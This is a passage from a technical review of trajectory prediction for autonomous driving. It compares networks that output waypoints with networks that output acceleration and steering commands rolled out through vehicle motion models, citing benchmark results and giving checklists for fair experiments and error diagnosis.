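| Output | mAP, all data | Final error, all data | mAP, 1% of data | Final error, 1% of data |
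|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.387 | 1.67 m | 0.170 | 3.76 m |
| Acceleration and steering, fixed variance | 0.361 | 1.77 m | 0.128 | 3.71 m |
| Acceleration and steering, learned variance | 0.382 | 1.68 m | 0.181 | 2.90 m |
| Acceleration and steering, propagated variance | 0.391 | 1.68 m | 0.186 | 2.83 m |
| Speed and heading, propagated variance | 0.391 | 1.66 m | 0.183 | 2.84 m |
| Velocity in x and y, propagated variance | 0.388 | 1.68 m | 0.191 | 2.80 m |
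| Acceleration in x and y, propagated variance | 0.389 | 1.67 m | 0.193 | 2.70 m |

The paper's reported gains of up to 8% with all the data and 50% with 1% of it are relative to the fixed-variance model, which is a weak baseline. In the rows with acceleration and steering, which give a fairer comparison, propagating the variance instead of learning it raises mAP by 2% with all the data and 3% with 1% of it. The best gain over waypoints is 1% with all the data and 14% with 1% of it. Most of the improvement on the small data set comes from the rollout itself, as the learned-variance model already cuts the final error from 3.76 to 2.90 m.

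With little data, predicting accelerations in x and y gave the best results, although these don't prevent a car from moving sideways. So at least part of the benefit comes from linking each position to the previous one, not from the vehicle's turning constraint. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to the input positions, mAP fell by 3.0% for waypoints, 2.0% for the acceleration-and-steering version and 1.3% for the rollout with learned variance.

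Their variance formulas are also simpler than those of Salzmann and colleagues because they leave out the covariance between speed and position. At each step they add the variance of the speed to that of the position, but a car that is faster than predicted is usually also further ahead. In the straight-road example with half-second steps and simple Euler, leaving out the covariance gives a standard deviation of 1.0 m after six seconds instead of 2.8 m. Training can compensate by inflating the spread of the commands, but then the spread no longer matches what drivers do, and the uncertainty in position still grows too slowly towards the end of the horizon.

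Chugh and Dorn avoid these approximations by drawing 16 command sequences from each network and rolling out each one. They used drone recordings of German highways to forecast five seconds of vehicle motion. A single network that did not predict uncertainty had an average error of 0.56 m, and averaging five networks that predicted command distributions reduced this to 0.44 m. Five networks without the distributions had an error of 0.58 m, so the improvement did not come from averaging alone.

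They then calibrated the predicted regions on 685 held-out scenes. For each time step, the software measures the errors relative to the predicted spread and scales the region until it contains 95% of the held-out positions. On new scenes, the scaled regions contained 95.4% to 95.7%. A table in the paper lists coverage before scaling as 62% and 67% for the two versions of the method, but according to the text, coverage was above target at most confidence levels and close to it near 95%. The text is probably more accurate, because scaling widened the regions by only 34% and 17%, whereas a Gaussian would need to be 63% wider to go from 67% to 95%. The 95% is an average over scenes at a single time step. Coverage could be much lower in rare manoeuvres, and the figure does not mean that 95% of whole trajectories stay inside their regions.

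### Checklist for the training set-up

1. Use the same motion model, integration method, time step and command limits in training as in the car.
2. Change each command slightly and compare the change in the loss with the computed gradient. Plot gradient size against time step and speed, and look for commands whose gradient is always zero.
3. Add 5 cm of noise to a trajectory with known commands, recover the commands, and measure the error. Repeat with a hard stop and a two-second swerve to see what the smoothing removes.
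4. Roll out the recovered commands from the starting state that the predictor will use. A network that copied its labels perfectly would still have the remaining position error.
5. Count how many recovered commands lie outside the limits, and inspect those cases before clipping them.
6. Express acceleration and steering errors in comparable units, and ignore curvature labels at standstill.
7. Track position error, command error and jerk separately during training, since any one of them can improve while another gets worse.
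8. Count how often each of the predicted futures is the closest to the recording. One that never wins receives no position training.
9. Check the limits on every sampled trajectory, and confirm that the trajectory passed to the planner is a rollout and not an average.
10. Measure the coverage of the uncertainty regions at each horizon on held-out data, with separate figures for turns, hard braking and standing starts.

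## Comparing commands with waypoints: what the experiments found

The cleanest way to compare the two output forms is to train the same network twice on the same data, once to output waypoints and once to output commands, and change nothing else. Most published tests also change the loss, the decoder (the part of the network that produces the output) or the tracking controller, and any of these can affect the score more than the output form does.

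### Accuracy when forecasting other vehicles

Cui and colleagues ran a nearly controlled comparison in 2019. They recorded 240 hours of manual driving in several US cities, yielding 7.8 million examples of moving vehicles sampled at 10 Hz. The networks in the table share image-processing layers and a loss, and each outputs three possible trajectories. The scores are for the trajectory with the highest predicted probability, which is a stricter test than scoring the most accurate of the three.

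| Output | Position error at 3 s | Position error at 6 s | Heading error at 3 s | Heading error at 6 s | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 1.34 m | 4.25 m | 4.8° | 7.7° | 26.0% |
| Waypoints, one after another | 1.35 m | 4.25 m | 4.2° | 7.2° | 22.9% |
| Waypoints and headings | 1.37 m | 4.32 m | 4.7° | 7.1° | 20.7% |
| Changes in position | 1.37 m | 4.28 m | 4.8° | 7.6° | 27.3% |
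| Commands for a bicycle model | 1.34 m | 4.21 m | 3.4° | 4.9° | 0% |

The position errors are effectively tied, since the 4 cm gap at six seconds is about 1% of the error and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. Adding up changes in position did not help by itself. The network that outputs its waypoints one after another could in principle have learned the vehicle's kinematics from the data, but it produced infeasible trajectories. Feasible trajectories are also not necessarily accurate. A tracker that holds the current steering and acceleration had no infeasible trajectories either, but its error at six seconds was 10.6 m.

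These recordings suited the command network because Cui and colleagues obtained their reference positions and headings from a tracker that used the same bicycle equations as the network's output layer. The tracker had brought the recorded motion closer to what the network could reproduce.

The result was worse on rougher recordings. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) added motion models to HPTR, an existing forecasting network that outputs positions. They used Argoverse 2, a set of 250,000 urban scenes, each with five seconds of history and six seconds of future. Vehicles and cyclists follow a unicycle model. Pedestrians follow a double integrator, in which the commands are accelerations in x and y, so a person can step sideways. Vehicles are limited to 8 m/s² of acceleration or braking and a curvature of 0.3 per metre.

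In the validation data, 27% of the recorded trajectories break these limits at one step or more, and some vehicles appear to accelerate at 202 m/s². A network that obeys the limits cannot match such a recording, so it scores worse even if its forecast is closer to what the vehicle really did. To estimate this effect, Baden and colleagues fitted feasible trajectories to the recordings and were left with an average error of 0.21 m and a final error of 0.57 m. They call this a lower bound on the error of any network that obeys the limits, which is not strictly true because their method picks the best command one step at a time, and a fit over the whole trajectory could come closer.

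The paper's most informative comparison is between two versions trained with the same loss for 15 epochs (passes through the data). The errors are for the best of six trajectories.

| Output | Average error, all | Final error, all | Final error, vehicles | Final error, pedestrians | Final error, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.82 m | 1.49 m | 1.73 m | 0.80 m | 1.93 m |
| Commands | 1.05 m | 1.80 m | 2.04 m | 0.88 m | 2.48 m |

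Predicting commands instead of waypoints raised the final error by 18% for vehicles and by 28% for cyclists, who make up only 2% of the scored road users. Baden and colleagues attribute the increase to the infeasible recordings. That seems to be only part of the cause, because the pedestrian error also rose, by 10%, even though the double integrator can reproduce the recorded pedestrian tracks to within a millimetre. The output form was not the only change, since the command version also generates its output step by step and has a separate output head for each type of road user. The uneven gradients of a long rollout may also have slowed its training.

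The final errors in the paper's headline comparison are much closer, at 1.51 m for the finished command network and 1.49 m for the waypoint network, but the command network had by then trained for 30 epochs instead of 15. It also had 17.7 million parameters instead of 15.2 million, and extra layers for interactions between road users. The original HPTR, trained for 75 epochs with a different loss, reached 1.28 m. Baden and colleagues could not train that long because it would have taken 30 days, so nobody knows how large the gap is after full training.

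Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference on the Waymo data, with final errors of 1.67 m for waypoints and 1.68 m for acceleration and steering. Across these three tests, predicting commands instead of waypoints increased the error by between nothing and about a fifth, and the increase was largest where the recordings fitted the motion model worst. Engineers can check this fit before training anything by fitting feasible trajectories to the recordings and measuring the remaining error.

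### How much the heading and feasibility gains are worth

Cui and colleagues usually compare the command network's heading error of 4.9° with the plain waypoint network's 7.7°. The plain network does not output headings, so they infer them from the direction between its predicted positions. A waypoint network that also outputs headings is a fairer comparison, and its error is 7.1°. On a car 4.5 m long, the remaining difference of about 2° moves the predicted front end by 9 cm relative to the centre. The predicted centre is itself more than 4 m off by then, though much of that error probably lies along the lane, where it matters less for sideways clearance. Commands do improve heading, but the gain is small in metres, and the tracker may have exaggerated it because its reference headings come from the same equations that the command network uses.

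The clearest improvement from predicting commands is in smoothness. Cui and colleagues compared the distributions of forecast and recorded turning rates using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. The distance for commands was less than half that for waypoints. In a right turn they examined closely, the waypoint network predicted sensible positions for the car, but the accelerations and turning rates implied by those positions jumped from step to step. These jumps would affect a planner that extrapolates a neighbour's acceleration much more than one that uses only the positions.

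The drop from 26% infeasible trajectories to none is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test covers only the turning radius and, according to Cui and colleagues, most failures came from headings interpolated for slow or stopping cars. Predicting the heading separately does not prevent such failures. A fifth of the trajectories with predicted headings still failed, probably because a small wobble in heading implies a tight turn at low speed. At 0.5 m/s, a car covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a 1° wobble between two steps implies a turning radius of 2.9 m, just below the 3 m threshold. At 10 m/s, the same wobble implies a radius of 57 m.

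The gap is even wider in *TPK*, where 88% of the original HPTR's trajectories were infeasible and none of the command network's were. The infeasible trajectories mainly broke the acceleration limit. If the software computes acceleration by differencing positions twice, a single waypoint placed 4 cm too far along the path gives −8 m/s², which is the limit. One such step among 60 makes the whole trajectory infeasible, while 17% of individual steps were infeasible. The percentages mostly measure jitter of a few centimetres and are a poor guide to how often the network forecasts an impossible manoeuvre. The command network's 0% also doesn't account for tyre grip, because the limits of Baden and colleagues allow a curvature of 0.3 per metre at any speed, which at 10 m/s is a lateral acceleration of 30 m/s².

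### Planning with raw commands and no tracking controller

Commands performed poorly in an early test of planning. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes networks trained at General Motors to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The team collected 500,000 samples from a rule-based driver that kept its lane and overtook parked cars. Their main network predicted five waypoints over the next 1.5 s and updated them every 0.1 s, and a standard tracking controller followed them.

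For comparison, they trained a network that output only the current steering, throttle and brake. It had 183.3 collisions per 100 miles, or about one every 900 m, compared with 12.7 per 100 miles for the waypoint network. They also tried a network that output a sequence of raw commands, which the simulator applied directly. It did worse than the single-command network, although the paper gives no figure.

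Glassner and colleagues suggest that the command sequence lacked feedback. A tracking controller measures the car's deviation from the planned path and corrects it, whereas a fixed sequence of commands is carried out without correction. At the test's average speed of 48 mph (21 m/s), a steering error of 0.001 per metre moves the car about half a metre sideways in 1.5 s. But the lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation if the network replaced its commands as often as its waypoints. In 0.1 s, the same error moves the car only about 2 mm, and the network then receives a new camera image taken from the car's actual position.

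The missing part was the controller. If software uses a motion model to convert the commands into a trajectory, the same tracking controller can follow it, and the objection no longer applies. Glassner and colleagues considered this step as a way to check commands for safety, and pointed out that it needs an accurate model of the particular car.

The study's other results show that training choices can easily matter more than the output form. Switching from a single command to waypoints cut collisions by a factor of 14, though the switch also added the controller and a loss that allows for two possible trajectories. Training the waypoint network to also estimate the car's distances to lane markings and other cars cut collisions by another factor of 15, to 0.83 per 100 miles, and one more epoch on the hardest examples brought them to zero.

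### One network with either output on NAVSIM

Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues (February 2026) ran the best-controlled planning comparison. They used CIL++ and MILE, two camera-based networks built to output throttle, steering and brake, and trained them on positions by converting the commands into motion with a bicycle or a clothoid model. For the waypoint versions, they replaced only the last layers, using new ones that output eight waypoints and headings at half-second intervals. The paper's main text describes these layers as a learned map from commands to waypoints, but according to its appendix they predict the waypoints directly.

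NAVSIM scores a plan out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and other qualities. Its navtest set uses recorded scenes where other traffic does not react. The navhard set adds a second stage that starts from positions off the recorded path, uses synthetic camera images and lets the traffic react. In the table, "on the road" and "extended comfort" are partial scores from that second stage. The rollouts use RK4 integration.

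| Network and output | navtest | navhard | On the road | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL++, waypoints | 84.5 | 21.0 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| CIL++, bicycle commands | 83.3 | 27.3 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| CIL++, clothoid commands | 82.5 | 27.3 | 69.9 | 61.1 |
| MILE, waypoints | 83.5 | 24.2 | 71.6 | 65.5 |
| MILE, bicycle commands | 82.7 | 28.2 | 75.3 | 59.2 |
| MILE, clothoid commands | 82.8 | 29.5 | 73.6 | 65.0 |

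Waypoints score slightly higher than commands on navtest and clearly lower on navhard. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues attribute this to the type of test. In a fixed scene, a flexible network can fit patterns in the data and the scoring formula, but in a reactive scene small errors build up and the motion model keeps the car steadier. The scores for staying on the road support this explanation. The unusual starting positions may matter as much as the reactive traffic. When a network receives an unfamiliar image, it can place waypoints anywhere, while a path computed from commands must at least continue from the car's current speed and heading.

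It is much more certain that commands beat waypoints on navhard than by how much. With Euler integration, both command versions of CIL++ scored 22.3, which reduces their lead over waypoints from 6.3 points to 1.3. The command versions of MILE scored 25.0 and 26.0, which reduces their lead from 4.0–5.3 points to 0.8–1.8. The better integrator therefore added 5.0 points for CIL++, nearly four times as much as switching from waypoints to Euler commands. Some of those 5.0 points may be chance variation between training runs, because training can compensate for much of the integration error and the same change of integrator lowered CIL++'s score on another benchmark. The paper does not report that variation for NAVSIM. Commands still scored higher than waypoints on navhard, and lower on navtest, with every combination of network, motion model and integrator.

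NAVSIM uses a tracking controller and a bicycle model to simulate a vehicle following the submitted waypoints, then scores the simulated motion, so small jitters in the waypoints largely disappear. Every network in the navtest comparison scored at least 99.9 out of 100 for comfort. NAVSIM is therefore poorly suited to measuring the benefits of feasible output.

The other feature, the apparent cap of 1 m/s² on braking, probably made the command networks less accurate. From 10 m/s, a car braking at that rate travels 32 m in the four seconds of the plan. A driver braking at 2 m/s², as in an ordinary stop, would travel 24 m, so the network's plan would end at least 8 m too far ahead. A command network with realistic braking might close the small gap on navtest.

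These networks are weak on extended comfort, which compares plans made at successive moments and penalises sudden changes between them. In the first stage of navhard, commands scored 73.8 and 69.8 with CIL++, against 68.9 for waypoints. With MILE, commands scored 66.7 and 70.7, against 74.7 for waypoints. Latent TransFuser, an older waypoint network, scored higher than all of these, with 79.1 in the first stage and 75.9 in the second. A rollout makes each plan smooth, but it does not stop the network from choosing a very different plan half a second later. To prevent that, the network would need its previous commands as an input or a penalty on changing them.

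### What the Bench2Drive and correlation results compare

The same paper reports much larger gains on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, but that experiment compared only command networks, trained either on recorded commands or on positions through a rollout. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues left out a waypoint network because including one would have required too many changes to the two networks.

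| Network | Trained on commands | Trained on positions, bicycle | Trained on positions, clothoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL++, driving score | 43.6 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| CIL++, route completed | 52.0% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| MILE, driving score | 51.7 | 67.7 | 58.6 |
| MILE, route completed | 56.6% | 84.9% | 80.3% |

The gains of 7 to 23 points are evidence for training through the rollout, but they don't show whether predicting commands leads to better driving than predicting waypoints. The study measured the gains on ten difficult routes. It used the same routes to choose the best version of each network from those saved during training, which inflates every score in the table. Each figure is based on three repeats of the simulation, without retraining the network.

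Comparing the saved versions as a group gives more robust evidence. Averaged over its ten best saved versions, CIL++ scored 13.7 when trained on commands and 59.6 when trained through the bicycle model. Training on commands alone may produce a usable network, but this depends heavily on stopping training at the right moment.

Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues also tested which error, measured on recordings, best indicates how well a network will drive. They rolled out the commands predicted by CIL++ models and the recorded commands, measured the distance between the two paths, and correlated it with the models' success rate in the simulator. This distance correlated with success more strongly than acceleration error did, and at least as strongly as steering error alone. All correlations were weaker in towns with multi-lane roads. Position error after a rollout is therefore the better guide for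 choosing between saved versions of a command network.

### Short and long horizons

The advantage can also depend on how far ahead the network predicts. *NaviDriveVLM* (March 2026) uses a large vision-language model to describe the scene and a smaller one to write the plan as text. The smaller model learned both output forms from 16,540 nuScenes examples, with command labels derived from a smoothed fit to the recorded waypoints.

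| Output | Error at 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s | At 6 s | Average over 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.200 m | 0.495 m | 0.934 m | 3.245 m | 1.285 m |
| Commands | 0.259 m | 0.571 m | 1.007 m | 2.911 m | 1.201 m |

The error with commands is 30% higher than with waypoints at one second, 8% higher at three seconds and 10% lower at six. A command network must start from the measured speed, and a speed error of 0.06 m/s is enough to produce the 6 cm gap at one second. A waypoint network can learn to correct for a speedometer that reads slightly high. Smoothing the labels may also blur the first moments of braking. At six seconds, these small errors matter less than the overall shape of the motion, which a rollout keeps consistent from one step to the next.

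This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the scoring makes the comparison harder to interpret. The network produces six candidate plans, and the evaluation keeps the one with the smallest average error over six seconds. This favors an output form whose candidates vary more, since one of them is more likely to be accurate at long range by chance. Command candidates may well vary more, because small differences in early commands grow into large differences in position. Scoring a single plan for each output form would show whether this affected the result.

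Both versions also receive a hint, such as "slight left" or "decelerate", which the researchers derived from the vehicle's recorded future motion. Without the hint or the camera images, the average error of the waypoint version rises from 1.285 to 1.515 m. The hint does not favour either output form, but it makes the errors lower than they would be on the road.

Neither gap should be the reason for choosing one output over the other for an ego vehicle. The gap at six seconds matters little because the car replaces its plan long before then. The 6 cm gap at one second is small compared with the average 0.26 m by which Kong and colleagues' test car strayed from its path at moderate speed. The longer horizon matters more when forecasting other vehicles, but the command network would then also have to estimate their starting speed from outside the vehicle.

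### Why Alpamayo-R1 dropped raw waypoints

NVIDIA first trained *Alpamayo-R1* on raw waypoints and found that noise in the recorded positions often hindered training. The car's controllers also smooth the trajectory they receive, so the car does not follow fine detail in the waypoints. The paper reports better closed-loop driving after switching to commands for a unicycle model, but gives no figures for the improvement.

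At least part of the benefit may come from cleaner labels rather than from predicting commands. The smoothed fit that produces the command labels removes most of the noise before training begins. An engineer could roll out the fitted commands to get equally clean positions and train a waypoint network on those. This version would be easy to make and would show whether the network needs to output commands at all, but no study described above includes it.

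The paper's published comparison of decoders does not answer the question either, because the two versions differ in how they generate a trajectory as well as in how they represent it. The baseline generates a trajectory as six tokens from a learned vocabulary, one after another, while the other version generates accelerations and curvatures by flow matching. Both versions are the same size and were trained on the same data.

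| | Six learned tokens | Commands by flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error over 6 s, best of six | 0.681 m | 0.644 m |
| Trajectories with comfortable acceleration | 44% | 97% |
| Distance between at-fault incidents in simulation | 0.59 ± 0.17 km | 1.27 ± 0.34 km |

The improvement in comfort is large, but the two versions differ in both how they represent the trajectory and how they generate it. Compressing 64 positions into six tokens loses detail, which could by itself make the acceleration uneven. Isolating the effect of the output form would require testing a flow-matching decoder that outputs waypoints.

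NVIDIA has kept control commands in its later models. Its *LLM Info*, a summary page last updated in August 2026, states that Alpamayo 1 (the new name for Alpamayo-R1), Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super all represent trajectories internally as acceleration and curvature under a unicycle model. Over the three releases, the average position error on NVIDIA's difficult test scenes fell from 1.22 m to 0.92 m and then 0.91 m, and the simulation score rose from 0.73 to 1.37 and then 1.50. Since all three models use the same representation, these gains must come from other changes, such as reinforcement learning in version 1.5 and the larger model and data set used for version 2.

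The three releases show that the approach works at scale and that a large developer chose to keep it. They are weaker evidence about cars on the road. NVIDIA describes the models as teachers that run in data centres and that developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. The smaller models can output either commands or waypoints.

### The results side by side

| Test | Measure | Waypoints | Commands | What else differed or favoured one side |
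|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | position error at 6 s | 4.25 m | 4.21 m | reference tracks came from the same bicycle model |
| Baden and colleagues | final error at 6 s, vehicles | 1.73 m | 2.04 m | infeasible recordings; step-by-step output and separate heads |
| Zheng and colleagues | final error at 8 s, vehicles | 1.67 m | 1.68 m | how the network computes its uncertainty |
| Glassner and colleagues | collisions per 100 miles | 12.7 | 183.3 for a single command; worse for a sequence | tracking controller only for waypoints |
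| Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, CIL++ | navtest score | 84.5 | 83.3 | braking probably capped at 1 m/s² |
| Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, CIL++ | navhard score | 21.0 | 27.3, or 22.3 with Euler | integration method |
| *NaviDriveVLM* | error at 1 s | 0.20 m | 0.26 m | smoothed labels for commands only |
| *NaviDriveVLM* | error at 6 s | 3.25 m | 2.91 m | best of six plans |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | average error over 6 s | 0.68 m (learned tokens) | 0.64 m | decoder |

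### Rules for a fair comparison

1. **Change only the output layer.** Use the same data, position loss, number of epochs and number of candidate trajectories for both versions. If the command network produces its output step by step, the waypoint network should too.
2. **Give both versions the same labels.** Fit smooth commands to the recordings, roll them out, and train both networks on the resulting positions. Train another waypoint network on the raw positions to see how much the smoothing contributes.
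3. **Check the limits against the recordings first.** Report how many recorded trajectories fall outside the limits and how closely a feasible trajectory can fit them. Then score both versions on all recordings and separately on the feasible ones. If commands lose only on the infeasible ones, noise is the likely reason, but look for genuine emergency manoeuvres among them.
4. **Add a rollout without a turning constraint.** Include a network that outputs accelerations in x and y, as Zheng and colleagues did. If it does as well as the bicycle model, the turning constraint is not what improves accuracy.
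5. **Give the waypoint network a fair chance on heading.** It should have its own heading output, and the software should hold the heading constant when the car is almost stationary.
6. **Integrate accurately.** Use the exact arc or RK4, then retrain with another method. If this changes the score by more than the output form does, the comparison is not yet reliable.
7. **Train each version several times.** If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, each version needs about 16s²/d² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level. If navtest scores vary by 0.8 points, a gap of 1.2 points, as for CIL++, calls for seven or eight runs of each version.
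8. **Report errors at several horizons for the most probable trajectory.** Scores for the best of six can go alongside, with the number of candidates stated. Give separate figures for turns, hard braking and starts from standstill, because steady driving dominates any average.
9. **Apply one feasibility test to both outputs and to the recordings.** Include lateral acceleration, and count infeasible steps as well as infeasible trajectories. Report by how much they exceed the limits, so that a 4 cm jitter does not count the same as a car that pivots on the spot.
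10. **Drive both versions with the same tracking controller.** Besides collisions and progress, record the distance between the planned and the driven path. If the waypoints are hard to follow, it will show there, even when the controller smooths the ride.

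## Where command rollouts go wrong and what they cannot express

A rollout can obey every limit and still put a car in the wrong lane. To find the cause, an engineer should first check whether the motion model could have produced the right trajectory. A replay test does this by searching for allowed commands whose rollout follows the recorded motion, then measuring the remaining distance between the two. If the fit is close, the fault lies in the starting state or in the commands the network chose. If the fit is poor, the model has the wrong parameters for that vehicle, the vehicle moved in a way the model excludes, or the recording is noisy. Noise makes the error jump from step to step, whereas a wrong model usually makes it drift steadily.

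### Errors that grow along the rollout

Each state in a rollout is computed from the one before, so an early error affects every later state. On a straight road at speed v, a starting heading error of e radians gives the predicted car a sideways speed of about v × e, which puts it about v × e × t off course after t seconds. A constant yaw-rate error b makes the heading error grow as b × t, so the sideways speed grows as v × b × t and the car ends up about v × b × t² / 2 off course. Similarly, a constant acceleration error c causes an error of c × t² / 2 in the distance travelled.

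The table applies these formulas to a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

| Error | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting heading wrong by 2° | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.1 m | 3.1 m |
| Starting speed wrong by 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Yaw-rate bias of 0.01 rad/s | 0.08 m | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 2.7 m |
| Acceleration bias of 0.1 m/s² | 0.05 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 1.8 m |

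If the network commands jerk or steering rate instead of acceleration or steering angle, a constant bias is summed one more time, and the position error grows with the cube of time. A jerk bias of 0.05 m/s³ puts the predicted position 1.8 m off after six seconds.

Biases of this size are easy to overlook. For the example car at 15 m/s, a bias of 0.01 rad/s corresponds to a front-wheel angle of 0.11°. Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, had to correct a constant 2.7° offset in the steering-wheel angle of their Nissan Leaf test car, equivalent to 0.16° at the front wheels. Without the correction, a six-second rollout at 15 m/s would end 4.1 m to one side.

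The way the error grows over time helps to identify its cause. An engineer can average the signed errors over many forecasts, separately along and across the direction of travel, and compare the averages at three and six seconds. The starting speed or heading is biased if the average error has doubled, and the commands are biased if it has quadrupled. Errors that vary between forecasts cancel in these averages, so the engineer can also rerun the rollouts from starting states smoothed with later measurements and attribute any error that disappears to the tracker.

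Position scores can miss a heading error altogether. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a vehicle's controller received artificial localisation errors. A constant heading error, with no position error, caused a tracking error of 0.29 m. Heading therefore needs its own check at the start of the rollout.

The starting acceleration is harder still to measure. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) made six-second forecasts for 24,984 Argoverse 2 scenes. Assuming each road user kept its latest velocity gave an average error of 4.40 m, while assuming it kept its latest acceleration gave 10.24 m. They estimated the acceleration from three positions 0.1 s apart. With positions 1 s apart, the constant-acceleration error fell to 5.98 m, probably because noise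 in the positions then has a hundredth of the effect on the estimated acceleration. A rollout that needs a starting acceleration, for instance to apply a jerk limit, should estimate it from a longer stretch of motion.

A network can sometimes correct an error in the car's starting heading. At 15 m/s, the example car can turn through 2° in 0.13 s without exceeding its lateral limit, straying only about 3 cm as it does so. But the network must first detect the error, perhaps from the lane direction or the car's earlier positions. The forecast then begins with a swerve that never happened. At very low speed, the network cannot make this quick correction because the car has to move forward to turn. A car with a turning radius of 5 m must travel 0.87 m to correct a 10° heading error. If the tracker has reversed the car's front and back, the forecast needs a half circle 10 m across.

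Waypoint errors need not accumulate in this way. A network that outputs all its waypoints at once does not compute the position at six seconds from the one at five, so it can place the last point in the correct lane even if the first is wrong. Its errors still grow with the horizon because the driver's choices become harder to predict, and in Cui and colleagues' tests its errors grew about as fast as the command network's. Networks that generate waypoints one after another are more prone to accumulating errors. Cui and colleagues cite a result from imitation learning, in which a network that errs with probability ε per step may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its own output. For 60 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the worst case is 3.6 mistakes, compared with 0.06 if errors did not compound.

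Waypoint networks also have to learn to use the vehicle's velocity, which is built into a rollout. Gadzhiev and Morochko's network, which outputs 60 positions at once, at first received only past positions and failed to learn this. Its average error on the validation scenes was 12.3 m, compared with 4.3 m for holding the velocity constant. Adding the changes in position as an input solved the problem.

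### Vehicle parameters that an observer has to guess

To predict another car's motion, a bicycle model needs that car's wheelbase, which no sensor measures directly. If the software assumes 2.64 m for a car whose wheelbase is 2.9 m, the same steering angle gives 10% too much curvature. In a bend of 100 m radius at 15 m/s, the predicted position is off by about 4 m after six seconds. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, warn that estimating the wheelbase from a vehicle's past motion can add noise and degrade the forecast.

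The reference point can also move. When a camera or lidar first detects only the back of a car, the tracker may underestimate the car's length. If the estimate grows from 3.5 to 4.5 m over one second while the rear bumper stays in the right place, the centre of the box moves forward by 0.5 m. This adds 0.5 m/s to the estimated speed, which puts the forecast 3 m too far ahead after six seconds. Tracking the visible rear edge avoids the problem.

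Some cars and many long vehicles also steer their rear wheels, so the middle of the rear axle does not move along the vehicle's heading. If the front and rear wheels all turn 5° in the same direction, the vehicle shifts 1.7 m sideways over 20 m without changing its heading. If the front wheels are at 20° and the rear wheels turn 5° the opposite way, the example car's curvature rises from 0.13 to about 0.16 per metre.

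Wheelbase and rear-steering faults cause errors that are near zero on straight roads, grow in turns and recur for the same vehicle. An engineer can find these faults by grouping the errors by vehicle and plotting them against the change in heading. With curvature commands, the rollout no longer depends on the wheelbase, but it still depends on the reference point and the rear steering.

A steering-angle rollout can be inaccurate even when the vehicle's dimensions are known exactly. Aertssen and colleagues measured the Leaf's wheelbase, fed its recorded steering and speed changes into a kinematic bicycle model, and restarted the five-second rollout from the measured state every 0.1 s. On circles of about 23 m radius, the lateral error averaged over the horizon was 0.38 m at a lateral acceleration of 1.5 m/s², 1.20 m at 4 m/s² and 2.88 m at 6 m/s². The predicted circles were too tight because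 the model leaves out tyre slip.

A dynamic model with linear tyres cut the three errors to 0.01, 0.30 and 0.46 m. A more detailed tyre model had a larger error than the linear one in the hardest turn, 0.67 m. Aertssen and colleagues attribute this to the tyre parameters, which assumed constant grip, and to flexing in the steering system. An observer knows none of these parameters for a passing car. A curvature command describes the path itself, so tyre slip does not change the predicted path, although the real driver has to steer more to follow it.

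### Motion outside the model

A skidding car does not travel in the direction it points. A collision can change a car's sideways speed by 3 m/s within a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 30 m/s² that no sensible command limit allows. If the car then slides sideways at 3 m/s, friction stops it after about 0.6 m on a dry road and 2.3 m on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2. A unicycle rollout cannot represent this sideways movement, so it either turns the sideways speed into forward speed or discards it.

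Software that clamps speed at zero to stop braking cars from rolling backwards also treats a car backing out of a parking space as stationary. The fix is to allow negative speeds and apply the clamp only when a braking command would change the direction of travel.

A trailer needs its own heading. If the hitch sits above the towing vehicle's rear axle, the trailer turns at a rate of

trailer yaw rate = (speed / trailer length) × sin(towing vehicle's heading − trailer's heading)

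where the length runs from the hitch to the trailer's axle. With a trailer length of 10 m, a lorry whose rear axle follows a circle of 15 m radius eventually pulls the trailer's axle round a circle of 11.2 m, almost 4 m further in. A forecaster that treats the combination as one rigid vehicle leaves that space empty. If it treats the two parts as separate cars, each can pass the replay test alone while the forecasts drift apart or overlap. The engineer should therefore also measure the distance between the two predicted hitch positions, which ought to stay at zero.

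A towed load also disturbs the motion of the vehicle pulling it. Rana and colleagues had their one-fifth-scale vehicle pull a cart that was new to its models. With a calibrated dynamic bicycle model, the vehicle strayed 0.13 m from the path on average at 2 m/s, more than twice as far as on any surface without the cart. The tyres hardly slip at that speed, so the cart is the likely cause.

Pedestrians can stop, turn on the spot and step sideways. When Baden and colleagues replayed recorded pedestrian tracks with a unicycle model, the average error was 0.52 m, and 6.2% of the tracks ended more than 2 m away. These errors come from the motion model alone, since no network predictions were involved.

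### Two recalls over mispredicted vehicles

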